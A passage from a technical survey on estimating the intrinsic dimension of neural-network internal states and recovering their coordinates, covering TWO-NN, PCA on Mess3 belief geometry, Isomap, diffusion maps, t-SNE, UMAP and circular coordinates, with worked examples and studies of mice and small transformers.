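Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. Since the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre, so that the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$, is $\mu^{-d}$. The second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of all points in one dimension, but for fewer than one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

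If $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of ratios no larger than $\mu$, then $F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}$, and therefore

$$d=-\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log\mu}$$

The formula does not depend on the density. Facco and colleagues sort the $N$ ratios, set $F$ to $i/N$ for the $i$-th smallest, and plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$. The slope of the best-fit line through the origin is their estimate of the dimension. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few extreme values can distort the fit.

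Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a version that is easier to calculate by hand:

$$\hat d=\frac{N-1}{\sum_i\log\mu_i}$$

For example, five points might have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.2. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.095, 0.182, 0.336, 0.470 and 0.788, which sum to 1.873. The estimated number of coordinates is 4/1.873, or 2.1. Fitting a line to the same ratios, without the largest, gives 3.1. Five ratios are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 0.9 to 5.5.

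With more points, the method handles bending well. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a rolled two-dimensional sheet, which spans three linear dimensions.

Noise is a bigger problem. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added noise. The true dimension was one, but the estimate was 2.99, because at the distance of the nearest neighbours the noise scattered points in every direction. The estimate fell to 1.56 when they used the ratio of the distances to the 250th and 500th neighbours, and to 1.00 when they used the 750th and 1,500th. The confidence interval around 1.56 was 1.557 to 1.562, which excluded the true value because the interval covers sampling error but not the error from choosing the wrong scale.

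Larger neighbourhoods include more of the manifold's curvature, so they are not always better. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise-curvature dilemma and notes that some researchers now estimate the dimension at a chosen scale instead of a single true dimension.

Even when nobody chooses a scale, the sample size sets one. With $N$ points on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes four times as many points in two dimensions, but about 17 million times as many in 24. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (Capelli, 2026) tested how this affects estimates, using simulations of a small molecule whose configurations have a known dimension of 24. The estimated dimension was 7.6 with 100 points and 15.6 with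 200,000, and it was still rising.

For a smooth manifold with moderate noise, Capelli derived the approximation

$$\hat d(N)\approx d+C\,N^{-2/d}+B\,N^{2/d}$$

As the sample grows, the $C$ term, which comes from curvature and uneven density, shrinks, while the $B$ term, which comes from noise, grows. With enough noisy data, the estimate approaches the number of noisy entries, which could be all 64 in a small residual stream. For the molecule, Capelli fitted versions of the formula without the noise term and extrapolated to estimates between 23.5 and 25.3.

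Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. For a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate stayed near two at around 1,000 points and rose with larger samples. In a neural network, much of what acts as noise is probably information about other variables. If so, a plateau shows how many coordinates vary strongly, and the network may well use others that vary less.

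### Five hidden processes in one network

Dimension estimates are most informative when competing theories predict different numbers. In their 2026 work on factored representations, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on five independent hidden processes. Three were versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, a process whose predictive vectors lie in a disc. At each step every process emitted a symbol, and a single token encoded all five symbols. The network received only the token's number, out of 432 possibilities, with no indication that the token represented several symbols.

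The predictive vector for each of the five processes has three entries, and normalization leaves two degrees of freedom. Storing the five vectors separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint vector has one entry for every combination of entries from the five vectors, so it has $3^5=243$ entries and, after normalization, 242 dimensions.

A smaller case shows how the two arrangements differ. Suppose two independent processes have two hidden states each, and the observer gives the first state of each a probability of $p$ and $q$. The separate arrangement is the point $(p,q)$ in a flat square. The joint arrangement is

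$$\left(pq,\ p(1-q),\ (1-p)q,\ (1-p)(1-q)\right)$$

which traces a curved surface inside a tetrahedron. Both have an intrinsic dimension of two, but the joint surface has a linear dimension of three. In the same way, both arrangements of the five processes have an intrinsic dimension of 10. A perfect nearest-neighbour estimator could not distinguish them, so Shai and colleagues used PCA.

At a threshold of 95%, the joint arrangement would need 135 directions and the separate arrangement would need 10. The number the network needed was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. Its residual stream had only 120 entries, too few for the full joint arrangement, but networks with 480-entry residual streams gave similar results.

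The number 11 is limited evidence on its own, because a network that stored only the latest token might give a similar count. The vectors that the network assigns to tokens before any processing already occupy about 12 directions, the number of degrees of freedom in the five symbols. But linear regression recovered the belief geometry of all five processes, which also depends on earlier tokens.

Shai and colleagues also tested whether each process has its own directions. They varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average for each fixed setting, and ran PCA. If the processes share no directions, the direction counts for the five processes should add up to the count for the combined data. After training, they added up to 14 and the combined count was 12, which suggests a little sharing.

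Matching counts would not prove that the directions are perpendicular. Data along two lines 30 degrees apart also need two directions at a 95% threshold. Shai and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between each pair of subspaces as well:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\min}}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace, and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines. The overlap is zero for perpendicular subspaces, one if the larger contains the smaller, and 0.75 for the two lines. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two directions of each process. This matches the predicted two dimensions per process.

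In another experiment, a random token replaced the correct one with probability $\varepsilon$. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, but a token that fits what the observer expected from one process is more likely to be genuine, which makes it better evidence about the other four. The observer's beliefs about the five processes become correlated, so five separate vectors no longer contain everything needed for the best forecast.

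At every noise level, the networks nevertheless began with the separate arrangement, falling to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05, they stayed close to 10 dimensions, and at higher noise levels they gradually used more. Measuring only an early copy of a high-noise network would therefore miss the correlations that the network later learned to represent.

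### When there is no single dimension

PCA and TWO-NN give a dimension estimate for almost any cloud of points, even one that isn't a manifold. The beliefs in Mess3 form a fractal, so a nearest-neighbour estimate of their dimension has to be interpreted differently.

One relevant quantity is the correlation dimension, which is the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ at small $r$, where $C(r)$ is the fraction of pairs of points closer together than $r$. Halving $r$ cuts this fraction to a half for points along a line and to a quarter for points that fill a triangle. For the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself, halving $r$ cuts the fraction to about a third, which gives a dimension of $\log 3/\log 2$, or about 1.58.

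The Sierpinski triangle's fractal dimension describes how densely it fills space at different scales, not how many coordinates it needs. The triangle contains loops at every scale, so no single continuous coordinate can distinguish all its points, even in a tiny region, and we need two.

The copies within the Mess3 fractal vary in size and shape, which makes its dimension harder to calculate. A nearest-neighbour estimate need not be a whole number and may vary with scale. PCA on the true beliefs gives two dimensions at any explained-variance threshold above 50%, because the three states are interchangeable, which makes the variance the same in both directions. *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) warns that the correlation dimension usually needs large samples and is sensitive to noise.

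A real network also has limited fractal detail. The transformer in the 2024 Mess3 experiment had a window of ten symbols, so it could receive only 88,572 different inputs. A random sample may include the same input twice. The distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero and the TWO-NN ratio is undefined, so researchers should remove duplicates first.

The dimension can also change within a single sequence. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, trained a transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3 with different settings. Each sequence came from only one version, and both used the same three symbols. An observer therefore has to infer which source is active as well as its hidden state. If $w$ is the probability of the first source, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the beliefs about the hidden state within each source, the full belief is

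$$\left(w\,b_1,\ (1-w)\,b_2\right)$$

This vector has six entries that sum to one, so it has five degrees of freedom. The part $w\,b_1$ lies in a triangle that grows with $w$ and shrinks to a point when $w$ is zero. Over all values of $w$, the possible values of $w\,b_1$ form a cone with a fractal cross-section, and those of $(1-w)\,b_2$ form another. As evidence accumulates, $w$ usually approaches zero or one, so one part shrinks toward zero and the other approaches a two-dimensional triangle.

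A linear map from the internal states recovered these beliefs with an R² of about 0.985 on new inputs, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. PCA needed fewer directions to explain the same share of variance when Ray and colleagues kept only inputs that made the source nearly certain. Keeping only late positions had a similar effect, but it was noisier because some long sequences remain ambiguous.

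The network could instead have stored the same information with both triangles at full size and $w$ as a separate coordinate. That also takes five dimensions, but the two triangles would still take up four of them after the source became clear. The drop in the number of directions is therefore some evidence for the cones.

Pooling all the states into one estimate would hide this change. Suppose, ignoring the fractal detail, that half the states have five-dimensional neighbourhoods and half have two-dimensional ones. The average of $\log\mu$ is $1/d$ in each group, so the pooled average is (1/5 + 1/2)/2 = 0.35, and the formula from Denti and colleagues gives about 1/0.35, or 2.9. Recording a different mix of states from the same network, with only a tenth of them five-dimensional, would lower the estimate to 2.1.

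A researcher should therefore report nearest-neighbour estimates at several sample sizes, with the typical neighbour distance for each, and PCA estimates with their threshold. Where the dimension may vary, they should also report results separately for different kinds of input. For the two-source network, this means grouping inputs by how certain an ideal observer would be about the source. Calculating that certainty requires knowing the rules of both processes. Nobody knows the rules that generate the text an ordinary language model processes, so researchers may have to group inputs by position in the text, which is a rougher substitute.

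## Coordinates from distances between states: Isomap, diffusion maps, t-SNE and UMAP

A dimension estimate gives the number of coordinates but not their values at each recorded state. Isomap, diffusion maps, t-SNE and UMAP are widely used to calculate those values. Each starts from the distances between states, measured using a metric the researcher chooses, and relies mainly on the short distances, because a straight line between distant states can leave a curved manifold.

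The algorithms therefore begin with a neighbour graph, which links each state either to its $k$ nearest neighbours or to every state within some radius $r$. Meila and Zhang note that a $k$-nearest-neighbour graph is more likely to be connected, but is harder to analyze mathematically. Choosing $k$ or $r$ is difficult because statistical methods are usually tuned by testing them on held-out data, and an embedding has no correct answer to test against.

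### Isomap: shortest paths

*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2000) introduced Isomap, which uses the neighbour graph to estimate geodesic distances. The length of each link is the straight-line distance between its two ends. The algorithm finds the length $d_{ij}$ of the shortest route through the links between every pair of points $i$ and $j$, then looks for coordinates whose straight-line distances match these lengths.

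That last step is classical multidimensional scaling, which converts a table of distances into positions. It first calculates

$$B_{ij}=-\tfrac12\left(d_{ij}^2-r_i-r_j+m\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the average squared distance from point $i$ to all the points, itself included, and $m$ is the average of the whole table of squared distances. If the distances come from points in flat space, $B_{ij}$ is the dot product of the two positions measured from the centre of the cloud. The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2,\dots$ of $B$ with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ then supply the coordinates. The first coordinate of point $i$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i)$, the second is $\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i)$, and so on.

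Five beads sit on a wire bent into the shape of a staple, at (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Each bead is one unit from the next. The end beads are two units apart in a straight line and four units apart along the wire. With a radius of 1.1, the graph links only adjacent beads, so the route between the end beads has the correct length of four. Their entry in $B$ is −½(16 − 6 − 6 + 4) = −4. $B$ has one non-zero eigenvalue, 10, and the resulting coordinates are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which are the beads' positions along the wire measured from the middle bead.

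If we raise the radius to 2, the end beads become neighbours and the route between them shrinks from four units to two. Such a link is called a shortcut, and a single one can distort much of the table because every route between the two regions can pass through it. On a rolled-up sheet, shortcuts appear as soon as the radius exceeds the gap between turns. If the radius is too small, the graph breaks into pieces with no route between them.

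Given enough points and a suitable neighbourhood size, Isomap is guaranteed to recover every distance correctly if the manifold can be unrolled flat without stretching and the unrolled region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Isomap then returns the local isometry discussed earlier.

A hole violates the second condition. Two points on opposite sides of a circular hole of radius $r$ are $2r$ apart in a straight line, but the shortest route around the edge is $\pi r$, which is 57% longer. The embedding therefore tends to enlarge the hole. A sphere violates the first condition, so Isomap can only approximate the distances along its surface.

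Isomap also needs a lot of computation. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of points, and the table of distances for 100,000 recorded states has ten billion entries. De Silva and Tenenbaum presented two variants in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. One needs less computation, and the other can undo a map that preserves angles but enlarges some regions more than others.

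### Diffusion maps and Laplacian eigenmaps

Diffusion maps replace the single shortest route with a random walk that can take any route. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, set out the calculation. Each pair of states gets a weight that falls with distance according to a Gaussian kernel:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

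The width $\varepsilon$ sets the size of a neighbourhood. If $\varepsilon = 1$, a state at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37, one at distance 2 gets 0.02, and one at distance 3 gets 0.0001.

The sum $s_i=\sum_j K_{ij}$ is large where states are crowded. The next step uses it to correct for uneven sampling, and then divides each row by its total:

$$\tilde K_{ij}=\frac{K_{ij}}{(s_i s_j)^{\alpha}},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{\tilde K_{ij}}{\sum_l \tilde K_{il}}$$

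Each row of $P$ sums to one, so we can read $P_{ij}$ as the probability that a walker at state $i$ moves next to state $j$. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of this matrix, which satisfy $P\varphi_k=\mu_k\varphi_k$, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The first, $\varphi_0$, has the same value everywhere and carries no information. State $i$ gets the coordinates

$$\left(\mu_1^{\tau}\varphi_1(i),\ \mu_2^{\tau}\varphi_2(i),\ \dots\right)$$

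where $\tau$ is the number of steps in the walk.

These eigenvectors, or modes, can be pictured as patterns of heat. Suppose the states form a metal strip and we heat it unevenly. Small hot spots fade quickly, while a temperature difference between the two ends fades slowly. The slowest pattern to fade is the first mode. It changes steadily from one end of the strip to the other, so it can serve as a coordinate for position along the strip.

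The straight-line distance between two states in the full set of these coordinates is their diffusion distance. It is small if random walks starting from the two states soon have similar probabilities of being at each point in the cloud. Because many routes contribute to this distance, a single false link usually distorts it less than it distorts distances in Isomap.

The result still depends on the width $\varepsilon$. A very large width makes all states almost equally close to each other, so the modes merge into one, while no walker can leave its starting point if the width is very small. Dsilva and colleagues often set $\varepsilon$ to the median distance between pairs of points, which may be too large for a tightly folded shape.

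The exponent $\alpha$ controls the correction for density. At $\alpha=0$ there is no correction, and the random walk stays longer in dense regions, so the embedding contracts those regions and stretches the sparse ones between them. At $\alpha=1$, the effect of density disappears in the limit of many points. Laplacian eigenmaps, a closely related method, uses the same kind of eigenvectors without this correction, sometimes with weights of 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs.

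The density correction can fail in practice. Meila and Zhang embedded simulated configurations of ethanol, which form the surface of a doughnut because the molecule has two rotating groups of atoms. The molecule spends most of its time in three low-energy regions, and the density varied so much that these regions appeared as sharp corners in the embedding even with $\alpha=1$.

### t-SNE and UMAP: matching neighbours

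Isomap and diffusion maps compute coordinates with one eigenvector calculation. t-SNE and UMAP instead place the points on a plane and move them gradually until neighbours on the plane match neighbours in the data.

For each state $i$, t-SNE converts distances into neighbour probabilities that sum to one, then averages the two directions so that $i$ and $j$ agree:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_l\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

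Here $n$ is the number of states. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from state to state, and the algorithm adjusts it until each state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. That number is the main setting, known as the perplexity. For positions $y_i$ on the plane, the corresponding probabilities are

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{l\neq m}(1+\lVert y_l-y_m\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

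and the algorithm moves the points to reduce

$$L=-\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

The change in $L$ as a point moves has one part that pulls the point towards its neighbours in the data and another that pushes it away from every other point on the plane. According to work that Meila and Zhang review, weakening the push makes the clusters less separate and the picture more like the output of Laplacian eigenmaps.

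The numerator of $q_{ij}$ falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian. At distance 3 it is 0.1, while the Gaussian kernel above gives 0.0001. Points that are only moderately dissimilar in the data can therefore end up far apart on the plane, so the width of a gap between two groups is a poor guide to the distance between them in the network.

UMAP gives each state a link of full strength to its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is. If $\delta_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour of $i$, the strengths of its links to its $k$ nearest neighbours are

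$$v_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert-\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right),\qquad v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$$

with $\sigma_i$ adjusted so that each state's strengths have the same total. On the plane, the strength of a link is $w_{ij}=1/(1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b})$, and UMAP reduces

$$L=-\sum_{i<j}\left[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\right]$$

The first term pulls linked states together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. A larger $k$ captures more of the overall shape. The minimum distance setting fixes $a$ and $b$, which determine how tightly the points can pack.

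Both algorithms preserve which points are near each other but lose most of the information about length and density. The axes of their plots have no meaning, because $L$ depends only on distances between points on the plane, so rotating the plot doesn't change $L$. If two crowded regions of the data share only a few links, the repulsion between them outweighs the attraction and exaggerates the gap. This is one way uneven sampling produces false clusters.

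### Unrolling a sheet with known coordinates

Candanedo and Patiño (2026), in *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction*, tested Isomap, UMAP and diffusion maps on a Swiss roll, a standard test shape, whose true coordinates they knew. They scattered points evenly over a flat sheet 60 units long and 10 wide, then rolled it up in three dimensions without stretching it. They used each method to embed the rolled points in one to eight dimensions, then in 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024.

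For each embedding $U$, Candanedo and Patiño fitted a linear readout to the true length and width $Q$,

$$Q\approx UL+b$$

and measured the remaining error. The readout uses the true answers, like a probe. It measures whether an embedding contains the right coordinates, which is an easier requirement than displaying them as its first two.

Isomap did best with few dimensions. It already recovered the sheet accurately, and adding more dimensions hardly helped, because paths through a graph only approximate distances along the sheet. UMAP was second best with few dimensions and improved as more were added. Diffusion maps started out worst but improved steadily and eventually overtook both.

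The sheet suits Isomap perfectly because it is flat and convex, with no noise or holes, so the ranking at low dimensions may not carry over to internal states. Diffusion maps win at higher dimensions partly because of how the methods are scored. Each larger set of diffusion coordinates contains all the smaller sets, so the error of a least-squares fit to the same points can't rise as coordinates are added, and Candanedo and Patiño report no test on separate points. The width also accounts for only 2.7% of the combined variance of the two true coordinates, so an embedding could miss it completely and still have a low total error.

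### Why the width comes sixth

Diffusion maps do miss the width at first, and we can calculate for how long. On an evenly sampled flat sheet, the modes approach products of cosines. If $s$ is the position along the length and $h$ the position across the width, they are

$$\varphi_{p,q}=\cos\left(\frac{p\pi s}{60}\right)\cos\left(\frac{q\pi h}{10}\right)$$

for whole numbers $p$ and $q$, and their squared frequencies are

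$$\left(\frac{p\pi}{60}\right)^2+\left(\frac{q\pi}{10}\right)^2=\left(\frac{\pi}{60}\right)^2\left(p^2+36q^2\right)$$

A mode with a lower frequency fades more slowly and comes earlier in the list. Leaving out the constant mode, the order is:

| Position in the list | $p$ | $q$ | $p^2+36q^2$ | What the mode describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Length |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Length |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | Length |
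| 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | Length |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 | Length |
| 6 and 7 (tied) | 6 | 0 | 36 | Length |
| 6 and 7 (tied) | 0 | 1 | 36 | Width |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 37 | Both |

The first mode determines the length, since $\cos(\pi s/60)$ falls steadily along the sheet. Even a linear readout from it accounts for 98.6% of the variance in length. The next four modes repeat the same information at higher frequencies, and the width first appears in a mode tied with the sixth. This agrees with Candanedo and Patiño's plots, in which pairing the first mode with the modes just after it gives only curves, and a sheet appears at the mode they number 5, counting from zero.

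When two modes have the same frequency, any mixture of them is also a mode. On a sheet of exactly these proportions, the algorithm may therefore return two coordinates that each combine length and width, instead of one that depends on width alone.

When the first two modes are plotted against each other, the two-dimensional sheet collapses onto a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$ makes the second mode a function of the first. Researchers call this shape a horseshoe. Dsilva and colleagues call modes like the second one repeated eigendirections, and point out that they arise whenever a strip is more than twice as long as it is wide. More data doesn't help, because the formula for the modes already assumes unlimited data.

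Chen and Meilă (2019), in *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios*, list several other algorithms with the same weakness, including the Hessian eigenmaps that Horan and colleagues applied to cat pictures. These algorithms rescale every coordinate to the same size and so lose the sheet's proportions, whereas Isomap keeps them. On the 60 by 10 sheet, the variance is 300 along the length, about 8 across the width and zero in every other direction, so Isomap's second coordinate is the width.

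UMAP can have the same problem, since it usually starts from the Laplacian eigenmaps layout. Meila and Zhang show that it turns a Swiss roll seven times as long as it is wide into a horseshoe with two clusters joined by a thin filament, although the sheet has none of these features. The starting layout was already collapsed, and UMAP could not unfold it through small moves that improve the match between neighbours.

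### Choosing among the modes

Dsilva and colleagues detect repeats by trying to predict each mode from the earlier ones. For mode $k$, they fit a linear function around each point, giving nearby points more weight and leaving out the point itself, and use it to make a prediction $\hat\varphi_k(i)$. The error is

$$r_k=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\left(\varphi_k(i)-\hat\varphi_k(i)\right)^2}{\sum_i\varphi_k(i)^2}}$$

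A value near zero means the mode repeats earlier ones, and a large value means it describes a new direction. The procedure kept the first two modes on one Swiss roll, and the first and fifth on another that was half as wide.

The eigenvalues $\mu$ of the chosen modes also indicate relative lengths, because the length in each direction is proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log\mu}$. For strips with length-to-width ratios of 2, 4 and 8, this relation gave estimates of 2.2, 4.1 and 8.7. The eigenvalues therefore restore some of what the rescaling removed, at least for evenly sampled data.

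A more realistic test used simulations of 1,000 cells moving left and right along a line, with a histogram of their positions as each data point. The time and the fraction of cells that initially moved right determined the histogram. The second coordinate appeared as the second, third or fourth mode, depending on how often the cells turned. Correlations between the coordinates and the true quantities were above 80% with a distance measure that accounts for how far cells would have to move to turn one histogram into another, but below 60% with straight-line distance.

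Chen and Meilă score a whole set of modes at once. At each point, they take small steps in $d$ perpendicular directions along the manifold and record how the chosen modes change. If the resulting vectors are nearly parallel, the modes duplicate one another, and the volume that the vectors span is close to zero. The score for a set $S$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\mathrm{Vol}_S(i)-\zeta\sum_{k\in S}\lambda_k$$

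where $\mathrm{Vol}_S(i)$ is that volume at point $i$ after scaling each vector to length one. The second term penalizes high frequencies $\lambda_k$, with a strength $\zeta$ that the researcher sets. Since the first mode can't be a repeat, the search always includes it. With 20 modes to choose from, that leaves only 19 possible pairs to test, or 969 sets of four.

The volume also reveals a subtler failure. Suppose we pair the sheet's first mode with its eighth, $\cos(\pi s/60)\cos(\pi h/10)$. The pair distinguishes most points, but halfway along the sheet both modes are zero at every width, so the entire middle line maps to one point. Chen and Meilă's score drops near such a collapse. The score requires the intrinsic dimension as an input, and it can't detect a crossing, where two distant parts of the manifold map to the same place without being squashed.

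### Coordinates from the brains of mice

The clearest success on recorded internal states comes from animals. Neuroscientists recorded about 500 cells at a time in the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, while mice ran back and forth along a track for water. They turned each video frame into a list with a one for each active cell and a zero for each inactive cell. They ran Laplacian eigenmaps on these lists and kept ten modes. Then they ran the algorithm again on those ten, with larger neighbourhoods, and kept three.

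The points formed clusters. Video of the mice showed that these clusters matched drinking and turning at each end of the track, and running in each direction. PCA had not separated them. The researchers then embedded each running cluster on its own and found a one-dimensional shape. They divided it into smaller clusters and ordered these by how often the activity moved from one to the next. The order tracked the mouse's position better than chance in all four animals.

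The embedding used no behavioural labels, but the researchers had already identified the running clusters when they chose to examine them more closely. They also had to match the ends of the line to the ends of the track, because the direction of a coordinate along a line is arbitrary.

In mice, the activity of cells that track head direction formed a ring, and position around the ring matched head direction up to a rotation and a reflection. A ring needs a circular coordinate, which none of these algorithms supplies by itself. The ring also appeared during REM sleep, when the head isn't turning. The researchers worked out from the sleep recordings alone which part of the ring each cell responded to, and used this to decode the head direction of the same mice when awake.

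Cells in a third brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex near the front of the brain, tracked how far through its current run the mouse was, regardless of direction. Nobody had labelled this variable, but it explained 67% of the variance in activity, compared with 48% for time and 40% for speed and acceleration together. The unsupervised embedding yielded a coordinate and led the researchers to a new hypothesis about its meaning, which they could check against behaviour.

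Kim, Sethna and colleagues use a different method in *Geometric model manifold of space, time, and belief in hippocampal cognitive maps*. They model the region around the data as a gently curved manifold, partly because existing techniques don't describe regions without data and make it hard to map an embedding back to neural activity. In recordings from thousands of hippocampal cells, they report finding separate directions for position, trial number and the mouse's belief about which of two tasks it was doing. The published account is a conference abstract and gives no accuracy figures.

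### Pictures of agents and latent reasoning

Studies of artificial networks have mostly used UMAP and t-SNE to make pictures. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a hidden target in a simulated maze, by a long route or by a shortcut that was sometimes open. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 64 units, which served as its memory. Liu and Borisyuk recorded this layer over 100 runs, used UMAP to reduce each state to two numbers, and grouped the points into four clusters. In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched parts of a journey. States from the long route and the shortcut tended to fall into different clusters.

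This suggested that the layer held the agent's intended route as well as its location. To test this, Liu and Borisyuk measured the distance between the two sets of states that preceded each route, using the original 64 dimensions rather than the picture. The distance increased during training and with use of the shortcut.

The separation could have grown because agents that behave differently also see different things. To rule this out, the researchers copied one agent's actions and fed the same journeys to all the others. The separation still increased with training. UMAP was therefore useful for raising the question, which the researchers answered by measuring distances in the full space. Neither step produced a coordinate, because the analysis distinguishes two routes without placing states on a scale.

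Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, plotted the internal states of CODI and COCONUT, two small language models that reason without writing words. The models pass through six internal states before answering a mathematics problem, so 8,792 problems gave 52,752 states of 768 numbers each. In the UMAP plot for COCONUT, each of the six steps occupied its own region. The plot for CODI had two main clusters, one containing the middle steps and the other containing the early and late steps.

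Duraipandian and colleagues state that they used these methods only for visualization and calculated all their measurements from the original vectors. That was wise, because they set UMAP to five neighbours and t-SNE to a perplexity of five. Neighbourhoods that small contain about 0.01% of the points and give little information about how the large regions should be arranged. The plots show step number, which was known in advance, and PCA also separated early from late steps in both models. The plots therefore don't supply a coordinate for the progress of the reasoning.

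*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five agents that played a video game. Its UMAP plots showed compact clusters for one agent and a diffuse cloud for another, but the points came from a separate autoencoder trained on the game images each agent had encountered, not from the agents' internal states. The difference may reflect where the agents went in the game, and is weak evidence about how they represented the game.

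### What the methods would return on the Mess3 triangle

None of these studies applied the four methods to the Mess3 network, so what follows is inferred from how the algorithms work. It assumes that the recorded states form an undistorted copy of the belief triangle and that little else varies, which makes the task easier for every method.

The choice of input sequences would matter more than usual. In sequences that Mess3 generates, the last three symbols are identical about 51% of the time, and the belief in one state is then always above 0.97. About half of the points therefore lie in three small corners that make up less than 0.3% of the triangle's area. If a researcher instead records each possible input once, as Shai and colleagues did in 2024, only about one point in nine comes from an input ending in three identical symbols.

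Isomap would probably return a triangle, up to rotation and reflection. The empty region at the centre has sides almost a fifth as long as the whole triangle's, so paths that have to go around it would be somewhat too long, and the smaller holes would add more detours. If points were sampled from Mess3's own distribution, a small $k$ could also disconnect the crowded corners from the rest. Even in the best case, Isomap would do no better than PCA here, because a belief triangle is already flat.

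Diffusion maps would not have the repeated-direction problem, provided the network stored the triangle without much stretching. The three hidden states are interchangeable, so the two modes that separate the corners have equal eigenvalues and together cover both dimensions. For an evenly filled triangle, the exact formulas for these modes give a deltoid, a figure with three sharp points and sides that curve inwards. Each belief would still have its own place, but the coordinates would not be linear in the probabilities, so a researcher who looked for straight sides would reject a genuine belief triangle. If the sampling followed Mess3 and there were no density correction, the figure would shrink towards three dense clusters connected by sparse regions.

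t-SNE and UMAP would probably show three islands, one for each hidden state that the observer can be nearly sure of, with smaller islands for different recent strings of symbols. That might correctly suggest that the process has three hidden states. It would not give the probabilities, because the distance of a point from each island depends on the balance of pull and push and on the density of the sample, as well as on the belief.

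## Coordinates for circular variables

Isomap, diffusion maps, t-SNE and UMAP all place states in flat space, which doesn't suit a variable that repeats, such as a compass direction or the phase of a rhythm. A direction plotted on a number line has to jump somewhere, which makes ordinary arithmetic go wrong. For example, the average of 350° and 10° should be north, but it comes out as 180°, which is south.

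A flat embedding avoids the jump by using two numbers, usually something close to the cosine and sine of the angle. Neither number alone determines the angle, since 60° and 300° have the same cosine. A researcher who doesn't know that the points form a ring may mistake the two numbers for two separate variables. If the ring is round and lies flat, the numbers are easy to convert back into an angle. But a real ring may twist through many dimensions, and its flat embedding can cross itself, giving two different angles the same coordinates.

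*Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) proposes an alternative that allows coordinates whose values lie on a circle. The method finds the number of loops from the data, then computes an angle for each. Earlier approaches either chose the target shape in advance or cut the manifold open.

### Growing balls around the points

Persistent homology counts the holes in a cloud of points. It places a small ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. At first each ball is a separate piece. As the balls meet, pieces merge, and a chain of overlapping balls may close into a loop, which vanishes when the balls fill its middle. In three or more dimensions, the balls can also enclose a void, like the space inside a football. A barcode has one bar for each piece, loop and void, running from the ball size at which it appears to the size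 at which it vanishes. Long bars count as structure, because chance gaps between neighbouring points usually close soon after they open.

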